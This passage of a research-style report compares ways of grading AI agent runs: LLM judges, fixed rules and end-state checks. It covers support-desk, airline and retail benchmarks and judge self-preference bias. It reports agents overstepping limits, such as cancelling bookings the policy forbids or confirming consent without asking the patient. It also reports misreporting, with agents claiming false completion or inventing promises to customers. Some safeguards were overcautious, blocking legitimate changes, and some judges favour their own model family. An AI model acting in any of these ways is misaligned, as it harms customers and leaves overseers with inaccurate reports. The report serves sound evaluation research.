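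These figures are stronger evidence than AgentPex's 83%, because expert advocates reviewed the cases and the rules concern things like consent. But a language model translates the agent's requests into actions that the code can check, and Vasudevan and colleagues didn't measure its accuracy on these runs. In seven of the hard cases, all 52 runs that reached the required outcomes broke a rule, usually by missing the same permission. This can mean that models share a weakness or that the requirement is hard to discover. In the scooter case, the consent form stated the requirement: the agent had to confirm that the patient had reviewed how to withdraw his consent. The agent ticked the box without asking him.

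*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes 555 customer-service tasks from Salesforce, a business software company. Each task has a contract that can specify the final records, required calls, forbidden actions and, in 164 tasks, the order of actions. On the 165 tasks with prohibitions, agents obeyed the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but met the whole contract in 66.8%, so about three-quarters of the failures on these tasks involved no prohibited behaviour.

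Some of those failures may come from flaws in the contracts. Each of the sixteen systems failed most often because its calls didn't match the required ones. Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that at least one reference solution passes each task, but this doesn't show that every required call is necessary. A contract that requires an unnecessary lookup has the same flaw as the reference path that required the airport list.

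## Planted errors in a simulated support desk

Cao and colleagues couldn't tell how many violations their judge missed, because people read only the runs it had flagged. A tester can avoid this problem by starting with correct runs and deliberately adding errors. Mohammadi did this in August 2026 with the simulated refund desk also used to test the required-order rule.

### One error per run

The agent in the experiment is a script that always does the right thing. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy for the item and checks eligibility. It then pays the authorised refund or passes the case to a person, and replies to the customer. Some customers are due a full refund and others a refund minus a restocking fee. The rest aren't eligible, for example because the return is late or the order belongs to someone else.

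A program plants each error by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the calls, so the tool results in the faulty run are genuine. The refund tool pays even if the agent never checked eligibility, because a stricter tool would block some of the errors. The set has 400 runs, with 100 correct runs and 50 for each of six errors. The program records which runs it changed and where, so nobody has to label them.

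Two of the judges used Qwen2.5 14B, a small model that runs on a single workstation. One saw only the customer's request and the final reply, and the other saw every step. A third grader was a set of eight fixed rules. The table gives the share of faulty runs that each one flagged:

| Planted error | Final state still right? | Reply changed? | Rules | Reply only | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
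| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | yes | no | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | yes | no | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Skips the eligibility check and refunds the full price | in half the runs | no | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | no | no | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before resolving the case | no | yes | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | yes | 0% | 50% | 18% |

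### Recall without detection

The reply-only judge flagged 76% of the runs in which the agent refunded the wrong amount. The judge couldn't have detected the error, because the agent's reply was identical to the one in the correct run.

Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their originals flagged

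A judge's paired discrimination is 1 if it flags every faulty run and none of the originals, and 0 if it flags both equally often. Seventeen of the wrong-amount runs had originals among the 100 correct runs. The judge flagged ten of those 17 faulty runs and ten of their originals, so its paired discrimination was 10/17 − 10/17 = 0. It also scored 0 on the other three errors that left the reply unchanged, even though its recall on all four errors ranged from 34% to 76%.

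Subtracting the judge's overall false-alarm rate, as Luo and Gao's net detection rate does, would not have revealed this. The judge flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs, so the net rate for the wrong-amount error is 0.76 − 0.33 = 0.43. But this error can occur only where there is a restocking fee, and the judge flagged correct replies unusually often in those cases. It flagged none of the 50 correct replies about late returns, non-refundable items and other people's orders. Pairing each faulty run with its original removes this difference because both involve the same customer and order.

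In October, Mohammadi reran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model. Recall on the four errors fell to between 20% and 26%, while paired discrimination stayed at zero. The judge had never been able to find these errors, but a team that tracked only recall would have thought it had become much worse at finding them.

### Five judges compared

The full comparison adds Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that also saw every step, and a majority vote over three verdicts from Qwen2.5 14B:

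| Judge | Recall | False alarms | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Reply only, 14B | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Every step, 14B | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Every step, 8B | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Every step, 14B, majority of three | 84% | 1% | 0.81 |

The 8B model has the best recall because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It also beats the reply-only judge by 0.85 to 0.71 on F1, a common score that combines recall with the share of alarms that are right. Flagging everything earns a high F1 here because three-quarters of the runs are faulty. The model did name the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so its explanations contained some information even though its alarms didn't.

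The majority vote took three times as long as a single verdict and was no better. Voting helps when a judge makes different mistakes each time, but most of the mistakes here were repeated. For 32 of the 42 invented promises that the majority missed, none of the three verdicts flagged the run.

Those promises were the main weakness of the judge that saw every step. The program added one of four invented sentences to an otherwise correct reply, promising a voucher, a replacement, a courier or a cancelled subscription. The judge flagged the voucher in all eight runs, but it flagged the other three sentences in only one of 42 runs combined. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, although the records showed no subscription. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge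 mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it. Asking separately whether the records support each statement in the reply might work better, but Mohammadi didn't test this.

### When most alarms are false

Three-quarters of the runs in the experiment are faulty, which would be a disaster in a real shop. Suppose instead that 5% of runs are faulty and the reply-only judge keeps the same recall and false-alarm rate. In 1,000 runs, it would produce these results:

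| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 faulty runs | 31 | 19 |
| 950 correct runs | 314 | 636 |

Only 31 of its 345 alarms, or 9%, would be right. Picking runs at random would be right 5% of the time, so the judge would save a human reviewer very little work. In general, if p is the share of faulty runs:

share of alarms that are right = recall × p / (recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

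The 14B judge that saw every step raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, so by this formula all its alarms would be right. But 100 runs are too few to establish that. The 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%, and at that rate only 55% of its alarms would be right. To be reasonably sure that at least 90% are right, a team would need to show that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.5%. If the measured recall is accurate, that would take roughly 735 correct runs with no false alarms.

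### Errors the agent makes by itself

Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. A language model, also Qwen2.5 14B, ran Mohammadi's support desk in 60 cases. The fixed rules and a check of the final result found faults in 13 of them, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The judge that saw every step flagged only six of these 13, although it flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. The planted early stops always ended with a promise to look into the matter, while the real agent often wrote as if it had solved the problem.

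The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47 runs that the rules had passed. It did better on these faults than on most of the planted ones because stopping early changes the reply. How much a reply-only judge misses therefore depends on which errors an agent actually makes, and the experiment doesn't measure that.

The judge that was given every step also flagged four of the 47 runs. If those were false alarms and 5% of runs were faulty, only about 22% of its alarms would be correct. This estimate is very rough because the samples are small and the same model was both agent and judge. The four flagged runs also each repeated a call, which might count as a fault that the rules can't detect.

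The experiment covers one kind of business and two small, fairly old models. Each faulty run contains a single artificial error, whereas real mistakes often lead to others. The exact figures probably won't hold elsewhere, but the zero on unchanged replies should hold for any model, however capable, given only the request and reply.

### Reply, final state or transcript

"Outcome grading" can mean reading the agent's final reply, inspecting the final state of the environment, or reading the whole transcript to decide whether the task succeeded. The experiment is evidence against grading the final reply, but not against inspecting the final state, which is how τ-bench grades its tasks.

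A program that compared the final refund or handover with the required one would flag 125 of the 300 faulty runs and none of the correct ones. Its recall would be 42%, lower than the reply-only judge's 61%. But if 5% of runs were faulty, it would raise about 21 alarms per 1,000 runs, all of them for faulty runs. It would miss the other 175 faulty runs because they end in the correct state.

The third method's result depends on the instructions as well as the evidence. When Qwen2.5 14B saw every step but was instructed to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on the unchanged replies was 0.69. It caught every refund that skipped the eligibility check, but only six of the 50 runs in which the agent never read the policy. When instructed to check each step, it scored 1.00. The same instructions didn't help when the judge could see only the reply.

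A transcript can also mislead readers about the final state. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested whether judge models could identify runs in which an agent wrongly claimed to have finished. Across five models and five kinds of prompt on τ²-bench, the best score was 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to rely on confident closing language.

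In *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), code that read the application's final state agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 desktop-computer tasks, while a judge that used the action log and screenshots agreed on 95. A screenshot may not show, for example, that an agent typed two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones. The comparison favours code somewhat, because the benchmark leaves out tasks that code can't check reliably. Before a round of automatic repairs, the code agreed with people on about 85% of the tasks.

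### What the judge needs to see

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied the paired method to agents that work with medical records. The study planted 416 errors, such as a tenfold overdose or an order for the wrong patient, and tested six models with up to 120 billion parameters. These are the average results when the judges had instructions to check each step:

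| What the judge saw | Discrimination, answer unchanged | Discrimination, answer changed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the tool results | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The tool results made a large difference because a judge has to see the real laboratory value to tell whether an agent has misreported it. The agent's reasoning didn't help, and it made misreported values harder to catch. Even with the full transcript, misreported values were the hardest errors to detect, much like the invented promises. In nine of the 40 explanations Ghafouri examined, the judge noted that the reported value contradicted the record but still passed the run.

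The study also gives some evidence that the layers catch one another's misses. Fixed rules caught 71% of the errors, and a majority vote of the judges caught 87%. About 3% of errors escaped both, close to the 4% expected if their misses were independent. The rules caught every skipped laboratory check but no wrong medical codes, while the majority vote caught every wrong code. The study can't show how often the rules raise false alarms, because correct runs were included only if they passed the rules.

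Giving a model judge better evidence can improve its accuracy more than switching to a better model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three models to check written answers with and without the source documents. The most expensive model cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Without the sources, the judges' accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7%, where guessing would score 50%. With the sources, it was between 77.5% and 79.5%. The study tested text answers rather than agent runs.

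Following a poorly informed judge can also make work worse. In another test, a model revised its work using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, and the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. When Kumar and colleagues asked the model to revise without feedback, the share rose to 87%.

A team may also be wrong about what its judge sees. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a program that turned agent records into text left out every tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps that the judges had to assess were blank. Two separate checking programs had passed the files. Claude Opus 5 usually declined to judge the blank steps, but other recent models often gave a verdict anyway. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 20 of the 26 blank steps that contained an error and 22 of the 27 that didn't. A simple precaution is to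 take a run whose important action appears only in a tool call and read the exact text that the judge receives.

An evaluation needs to act on the errors its judge notices. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the ordering agent whose live judge reported no failures in 100 rounds while human reviewers found 23 defects. In a later set of 220 rounds, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of them. Most concerned order confirmations or the contents of the cart, but the rubric had no category for these, so the judge almost always recorded them under "brand voice". The software that decided whether a round had failed did not use the rubric.

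Connecting the notes to that decision would probably introduce false alarms. The judge wrote notes on 57% of its rounds. When two people independently labelled a sample of 80 rounds, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in nine (11%). Unless the two sets of rounds were very different, many of the judge's notes were false alarms.

### Judges that can inspect the environment

A judge can look for evidence itself instead of relying on the transcript. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the term "agent-as-a-judge" for evaluators that plan checks and use tools to carry them out. In the refund shop, such a judge could open the payment records to see whether the shop had sent the money.

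In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools help a model judge agent runs, using 516 runs from 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office documents. For the files, databases and documents, they replayed each agent's actions to restore the final state and then let the judge inspect it. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's average F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1, so a weaker model with tools can match a stronger one without them.

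F1 again hides part of the result. In this benchmark it measures how well a judge recognises successful runs, and the published error rates imply that 58 of the 129 file runs succeeded. A judge that passed every file run would therefore score 62, slightly more than DeepSeek's 60 without tools. DeepSeek's error rates are more informative:

| Task | Faulty runs flagged, without → with tools | Correct runs flagged, without → with tools |
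|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 56% → 59% | 30% → 17% |
| Deep web search | 79% → 64% | 49% → 17% |
| Files | 50% → 51% | 30% → 9% |
| Databases | 30% → 43% | 11% → 6% |
| Presentations | 89% → 89% | 54% → 21% |
| Text documents | 61% → 72% | 25% → 17% |
| Spreadsheets | 67% → 81% | 28% → 21% |

Much of DeepSeek's improvement came from raising fewer false alarms. Even with tools, it passed about half of the faulty file runs and more than half of the faulty database runs. GPT-5 mini, by contrast, found more faults with tools in six of the seven categories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse with tools on the file tasks, where its F1 fell from 69.8 to 62.7.

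When DeepSeek had tools, at least three-quarters of its errors in every category came from misreading the results or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence, rather than from a lack of access to evidence. In one task, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each in the original place. The judge compared the files, found the remaining copies and recognised that a strict reading of the task required moving them too, but it passed the run because the agent's interpretation was "defensible". The benchmark's own checking code failed the run because it requires that no copies remain.

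## Airline and retail requests scored by four methods

A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The policy doesn't allow the cancellation, so the agent should refuse, but it cancels anyway and the conversation ends politely. The end-state check fails this run because the final database differs from the required one, while a judge that reads the conversation passes it.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) questions whether a judge can replace a check against the correct final database. Companies often use a judge because nobody prepares that database for a real customer's request. Im collected 2,160 runs on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench. Two agents, based on GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, attempted each task three times under each of four safeguard settings.

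### The four methods

Im scored every run in four ways:

1. The end-state check is the benchmark's own scoring against a prepared answer.
2. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls. It sees neither the prepared answer nor the policy.
3. The judge with the policy is the same model with the same instructions plus the full policy document.
4. The change rule is code that compares two facts: whether the task calls for a change to the database, and whether the agent made one.

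The change rule has four possible results:

| | Agent made a change | Agent made no change |
|---|---|---|
| Task calls for a change | Correct action (pass) | Missed action (fail) |
| Task calls for no change | Premature commitment (fail) | Correct refusal (pass) |

The forbidden cancellation is a premature commitment. The rule doesn't check what the agent changed, so if a customer was allowed to cancel only one of two reservations and the agent cancelled the other, the run would still pass.

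### The same verdict and the right verdict

A grader is reliable if it gives the same verdict each time it scores a run, and valid if its verdicts are right. Im's judge scored each run twice and gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of runs, but its verdicts matched the end-state check on only 56.2%.

Almost all the disagreements were over runs that the judge passed and the end-state check failed. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the check failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the check passed. It passed 96% of all runs. The judge agreed with the check on 56.2% of runs, less than three points more than the 53.4% that a grader would have achieved by passing every run.

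Passing nearly everything only partly explains the judge's consistency. Im's figures imply a kappa of about 0.82 between the judge's two verdicts, but only about 0.07 between the judge and the end-state check. The judge failed far too few runs, but when it did fail one, the end-state check usually agreed (78 times out of 95).

Repeating a verdict can reveal some errors. If a judge passes a run once and fails it once, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so:

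average error rate ≥ share of runs with two different verdicts / 2

For Im's judge, the minimum is 0.9%. Repetition sets no maximum, because a judge that passes the forbidden cancellation twice is wrong twice.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found a similar gap across 21 judges and about 541,000 judgements of chatbot answers. Two judges in commercial use scored above 0.95 for repeatability but had a severe position bias, meaning the order of the answers affected their choice.

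A judge can be both reliable and valid. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge scored agents against written criteria. Two runs disagreed with each other on 3.3% of 941 decisions, and with human judgements on 3.6% and 3.4%. A repeat test alone would hardly distinguish this judge from Im's.

### Three questions for human reviewers

The end-state check can be wrong too, as the airline loophole and the faulty answer keys showed. Im and a colleague therefore labelled 120 of the runs independently, without seeing the prepared answers or any method's verdict. They answered three questions:

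1. Did the agent handle a legitimate request correctly, or properly refuse an illegitimate one?
2. Did it comply with the policy?
3. Did it make the right decision about changing the database?

The labels can differ within a run. If the agent correctly confirms a permitted request but applies it to the wrong item, the labels are no, yes and no.

The reviewers agreed on 84% of runs for the first question (κ = 0.69) and 75% for the third (κ = 0.48). On policy compliance they agreed on only 65%. They met, decided to judge compliance by the state at the end of the conversation, and labelled that question again. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa stayed at about 0.31 because both reviewers now answered "yes" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance. They then met to settle the remaining disagreements, which affected 62 of the 120 runs.

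The table shows how often each method matched the final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 runs:

| Method | Task handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision on change |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state check | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Change rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| "Yes" every time | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

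The end-state check came closest to the reviewers on the first and third questions. On the first question, it wrongly failed 11.2% of runs and wrongly passed 7.0%, while the judge wrongly passed 39.9%.

No method did better on policy compliance than answering "yes" every time. This is partly a problem with the question, since two people with the same policy document often couldn't agree on the answer. Under the revised criterion, a mistake also doesn't count against the agent if the agent corrects it before the conversation ends. Im draws no conclusion about which method is best at judging compliance.

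The labels aren't fully independent of the study, because one reviewer designed it and the other worked at the same company. But the main results for the first and third questions held when Im repeated the analysis using only the labels the two had independently agreed on.

### Eleven forbidden changes

The reviewers confirmed 11 forbidden changes like the cancellation. The original judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. It had seen shortened versions of long conversations, so Im repeated the test with full transcripts and added two stronger models:

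| Method | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Change rule | 0 | 2 |
| End-state check | 0 | 9 |

The policy hardly affected the weaker judges, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol fail almost three-quarters of the runs that the reviewers considered fully correct. Some of those 40 runs may contain real violations, such as a skipped confirmation, that the reviewers excused or missed. Even so, a company that used this judge would have to recheck most of its good runs.

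The change rule's perfect result is unsurprising, because Im's definition of a forbidden change requires that the agent made a change when the task called for none, which is exactly what the rule flags. A fairer test is the 53 runs in which the reviewers considered the decision about a change wrong for any reason. The rule caught 24 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the end-state check caught 40. In most of the runs the rule missed, the agent made an expected change but got its content or timing wrong.

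Eleven cases are also very few. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly passed six of them, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 23% to 83%. The true uncertainty is larger because some of the cases may come from the same task. Im also chose the 120 runs partly by how the methods disagreed, which could affect the raw counts. The full set gives some reassurance that the original judge's result isn't only due to this selection. Of the roughly 490 runs that both the end-state check and the change rule failed, the judge passed about 88%, though these runs include missed changes as well as forbidden ones.

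With the safeguards off, agents made forbidden changes in 58 of 300 airline runs but only two of 240 retail runs. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones the agent should refuse. If Im's classification is similar, the agents made a forbidden change in about 40% of the airline runs that called for a refusal. Both agents use models from April 2025, so current agents may do better.

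Judges seem to do better when they have a specific result to look for. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a GPT-4.1 judge received notes on what the agent had to achieve in each τ²-bench airline task. The judge's kappa with human reviewers was 0.84 for a GPT-5 agent and 0.71 for a GPT-4.1 agent, though each figure comes from about ten runs. In *RideWay* (2026), a panel of judges that saw the final state of the system agreed with a human reviewer on 90.7% of 75 runs.

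### Deriving the expected change from a policy

The change rule needs one fact that a deployed service usually doesn't have: whether the request should lead to a change. Im suggests that a company specify this for each type of request. That wouldn't be enough for cancellations, because the right response depends on the booking. Kang and colleagues list the airline's conditions, which amount to:

agent may cancel = no flight already flown AND (booked within 24 hours OR airline cancelled the flight OR business class OR insurance covers the reason)

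Code can check nearly all of the cancellation policy from the airline's records. The customer's reason matters only if she has insurance and no other condition allows the cancellation. If an uninsured economy passenger booked three days ago and her flight is on time, code can mark any cancellation as forbidden without reading the conversation. It should use the records as they stood when the agent acted, since the airline might cancel the flight an hour later.

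However, this supplies only half of the four-cell table, because the policy specifies whether the agent may cancel but not whether the customer still wants to cancel. To find an agent that wrongly refuses, a person or model has to read the conversation and determine what the customer asked for.

Kang and colleagues divide the whole airline policy into 43 requirements. Code can check 14 of them from the details of the agent's call, while the other 29 depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup. They label ten of those 29 as depending only on a lookup, so a service with access to its records could check 24 requirements with code. The other 19 depend on what somebody said.

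Translating the policy into code introduces errors. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model write rules from the τ²-bench policies, then used other code to check them. This code repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules. One faulty rule, written from an instruction to verify the customer before any action, blocked every tool until the customer was verified, including the two tools needed for verification.

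Such checks don't show whether a working rule is too strict. During development, one rule blocked 95.9% of the relevant calls in runs that had succeeded. The researchers discovered this by replaying the rules on old transcripts, which any company with records of successful runs could do.

The code that applies a rule can also be wrong. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) checked 300 old τ-bench runs against rules for forbidden cancellations and other changes. The first program matched tool calls to results by an identifier that most of the records reuse, so it paired some completed actions with unrelated results. An independent rewrite exposed the mistake.

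For requirements that depend on the conversation, a model can check each proposed change separately. *Think Before You Act* (2026) turns the airline policy into 86 yes-or-no questions, including whether any of the four alternative grounds for cancellation applies. Kang and colleagues gave a model the policy, the conversation and a checklist for each type of change, and let it block the agent's calls. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both agent and checker, the agent succeeded in all four trials on all 24 refusal tasks, up from 23. It did so on 15 of the 26 tasks that required a change, up from 13. Giving a model the policy therefore doesn't always make it too strict, although Kang and colleagues tested different models from Im and didn't ask them to grade whole runs.

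The checker needs complete evidence. Im's safeguards also used a model to review proposed changes, but didn't significantly reduce forbidden ones. In one retail run, the model rejected a legitimate order change five times, mainly because it couldn't confirm the order's status. The status was in the shop's records, but the software had cut off each message after 800 characters.

An agent may not see every fact that a policy depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested five models on 60 risky cases where the agent lacked such facts, and each model broke the policy in at least 54. An evaluator with only the transcript would lack them too. Checking each action separately can also miss a violation that arises only from the whole sequence, as *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) points out. Upgrading a ticket to get around a ban on changing flights may be one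 example.

### AgentRewardBench and newer tests of graders

Im's ranking of the methods doesn't hold everywhere, because some fixed rules are much worse than an end-state check. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents, then compared the labels with verdicts from the benchmarks' own rules and 12 model judges. The rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. For example, one rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave the name in a full sentence.

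The judges made the opposite mistake more often. The experts marked as failures at least 30% of the runs that each judge passed. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

These are the success rates on one of the benchmarks, WebArena:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
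| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overestimated every agent and the rules underestimated every agent. Both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, which the experts had placed nine points ahead.

Newer judges are better, but they still pass some failed runs. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 human-labelled runs by agents that operate computers and phones. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 89.7% of the runs correctly. It passed 11% of the failed runs, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. On 284 especially hard runs, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, about what a judge would score by failing every run. Across all the judges, wrong passes outnumbered wrong failures three to one.

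The accuracy of code checks also varies. In *SCALECUA* (2026), code checks for automatically generated computer tasks agreed with experts on 82.5% of 160 runs. Expert labels are open to dispute too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), Rosset, Sharma and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had marked as successful and judged eight of them failures under the paper's own guidelines.

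Rosset and colleagues also tested the effect of upgrading the model behind an existing judge. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in one web judge cut the share of failed runs that the judge passed from 45% to 10%, but raised the share of successful runs that it failed from 24% to 44%. GPT-5.6 Sol was likewise stricter than the weaker judges in Im's test. After such an upgrade, an agent's score could fall even if the agent hasn't changed.

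## Four model families judging one another's answers

An agent's score can depend on the model behind the judge, partly because language models tend to rate their own text more highly than other judges do. This was the worry about using GPT-5 to judge τ-bench runs and GPT-5.6 Sol to judge desktop tasks. The usual precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the agent's, which takes little work because the team only has to send the same transcripts to a different model. How much this helps depends on how strongly models favor their own text and on whether models from different families make different mistakes.

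### Separating self-preference from quality

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) recounts the first findings, from 2023 and 2024. Zheng and colleagues reported that the order of two answers influenced model judges and that they favoured long answers and answers like their own. Panickssery and colleagues then found that models could recognise their own text, and that the better a model was at this, the more it favoured that text.

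These results are hard to interpret because a strong model may pick its own answer simply because it is better. Later researchers used questions with known answers and counted only votes for the judge's own wrong answer over a right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a further problem. The questions a model gets wrong are usually ones it finds difficult, so it may be guessing when it judges them. They added a control in which the same judge compares the right answer with another model's wrong one:

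self-preference = support for own wrong answer − support for another model's wrong answer

A judge's "support" for an answer is the probability that it votes for that answer. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% support on average and other models' wrong answers about 43%, so only 19 points count as self-preference. On one of Panickssery's news-summary tasks, GPT-4 gave 49% support to its own inferior summaries and about 67% to other models' inferior summaries, the opposite of self-preference. On average, the control explained 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. The remaining self-preference was most consistent among the Qwen2.5 models.

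In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used questions with no single right answer. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models, and kept only pairs of answers with nearly equal scores. They then measured how often each model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, and subtracted a baseline from pairs written by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no significant preference either way.

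Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by asking judges to pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice. This cut the bias of the most biased models by 31.5% on average.

The bias measurements depend on how well GPT-5 and Gemini matched the answers for quality. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was only 0.66. If both slightly undervalued LongCat's answers, a fair judgement of those answers by LongCat would look like bias.

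Comparing how different judges rank the same answer avoids the need for matched answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken the effect. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the effect by only about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

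### The crossed experiment

In September 2026, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used the same idea to measure preference for a whole family. They chose four families of open models: Llama 3.1 from Meta, Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba, Gemma 2 from Google and Yi 1.5 from 01.AI. No judge scored text that it had written itself. Each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders:

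194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 verdicts

An answer gets 1 point if it wins in both orders, 0.5 if each answer wins once, and 0 if it loses in both. Let P(j, c) be the average points that the judge from family j gives to answers from family c. Each comparison divides one point between two answers, so a judge's averages for the four families add up to 2.

The obvious way to look for bias is to compare how a judge treats its own family with how it treats the others:

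score across candidates = P(f, f) − average of P(f, c) over the other three families c

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620. That leaves 1.380 for the other three families, or 0.460 each on average, so Qwen's score is 0.620 − 0.460 = 0.160. Part of this apparently strong bias comes from Qwen having written better answers, since the other three judges gave them 0.544 on average, and a family of average quality would get 0.5.

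Awuni and colleagues instead compare how different judges treat the same family's answers:

score on the same candidate = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other three judges j

For Qwen, this is 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076, less than half the first score. The table shows both calculations for all four families:

| Family | Own judge's support | Own judge's average for other families | Other judges' average for this family | Score across candidates | Score on the same candidate |
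|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

(Llama's last score differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.)

Some algebra shows what goes wrong with the first score. Let q be the amount by which a family's answers are better than average, and e the extra support they get from their own family's judge. Because the totals are fixed, a family that is q above average leaves the other three q/3 below average, and the same applies to e. The two scores are then:

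score across candidates = 4/3 × (q + e)

score on the same candidate = 4/3 × e

Answer quality doesn't affect the second score because every judge is scoring the same answers. It raised Qwen's first score by 0.084 and lowered Yi's by 0.080. Qwen's judge therefore seems very biased and Yi's unbiased by the first method, although their preferences are equally strong by the second.

Judges favour answers from their own model family by an average of 6.7 percentage points, with a range of 3.4 to 8.4. In one top ten from the chatbot leaderboard AlpacaEval, eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were smaller than 6.7 points. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison suggests that the choice of judge could matter when models have similar scores.

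The second score is still relative, so it can't show whether the Qwen judge overrates Qwen's answers or the other judges underrate them. The average also depends a good deal on the Qwen judge. Removing that judge lowers the average to 3.7 points, while removing any other leaves it between 7.1 and 9.1.

### Human labels and predictable text

A judge might favour its own family's answers because it detects real merits that other judges miss. To test this, Awuni and colleagues had three human annotators label 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The researchers excluded one annotator under rules set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs.

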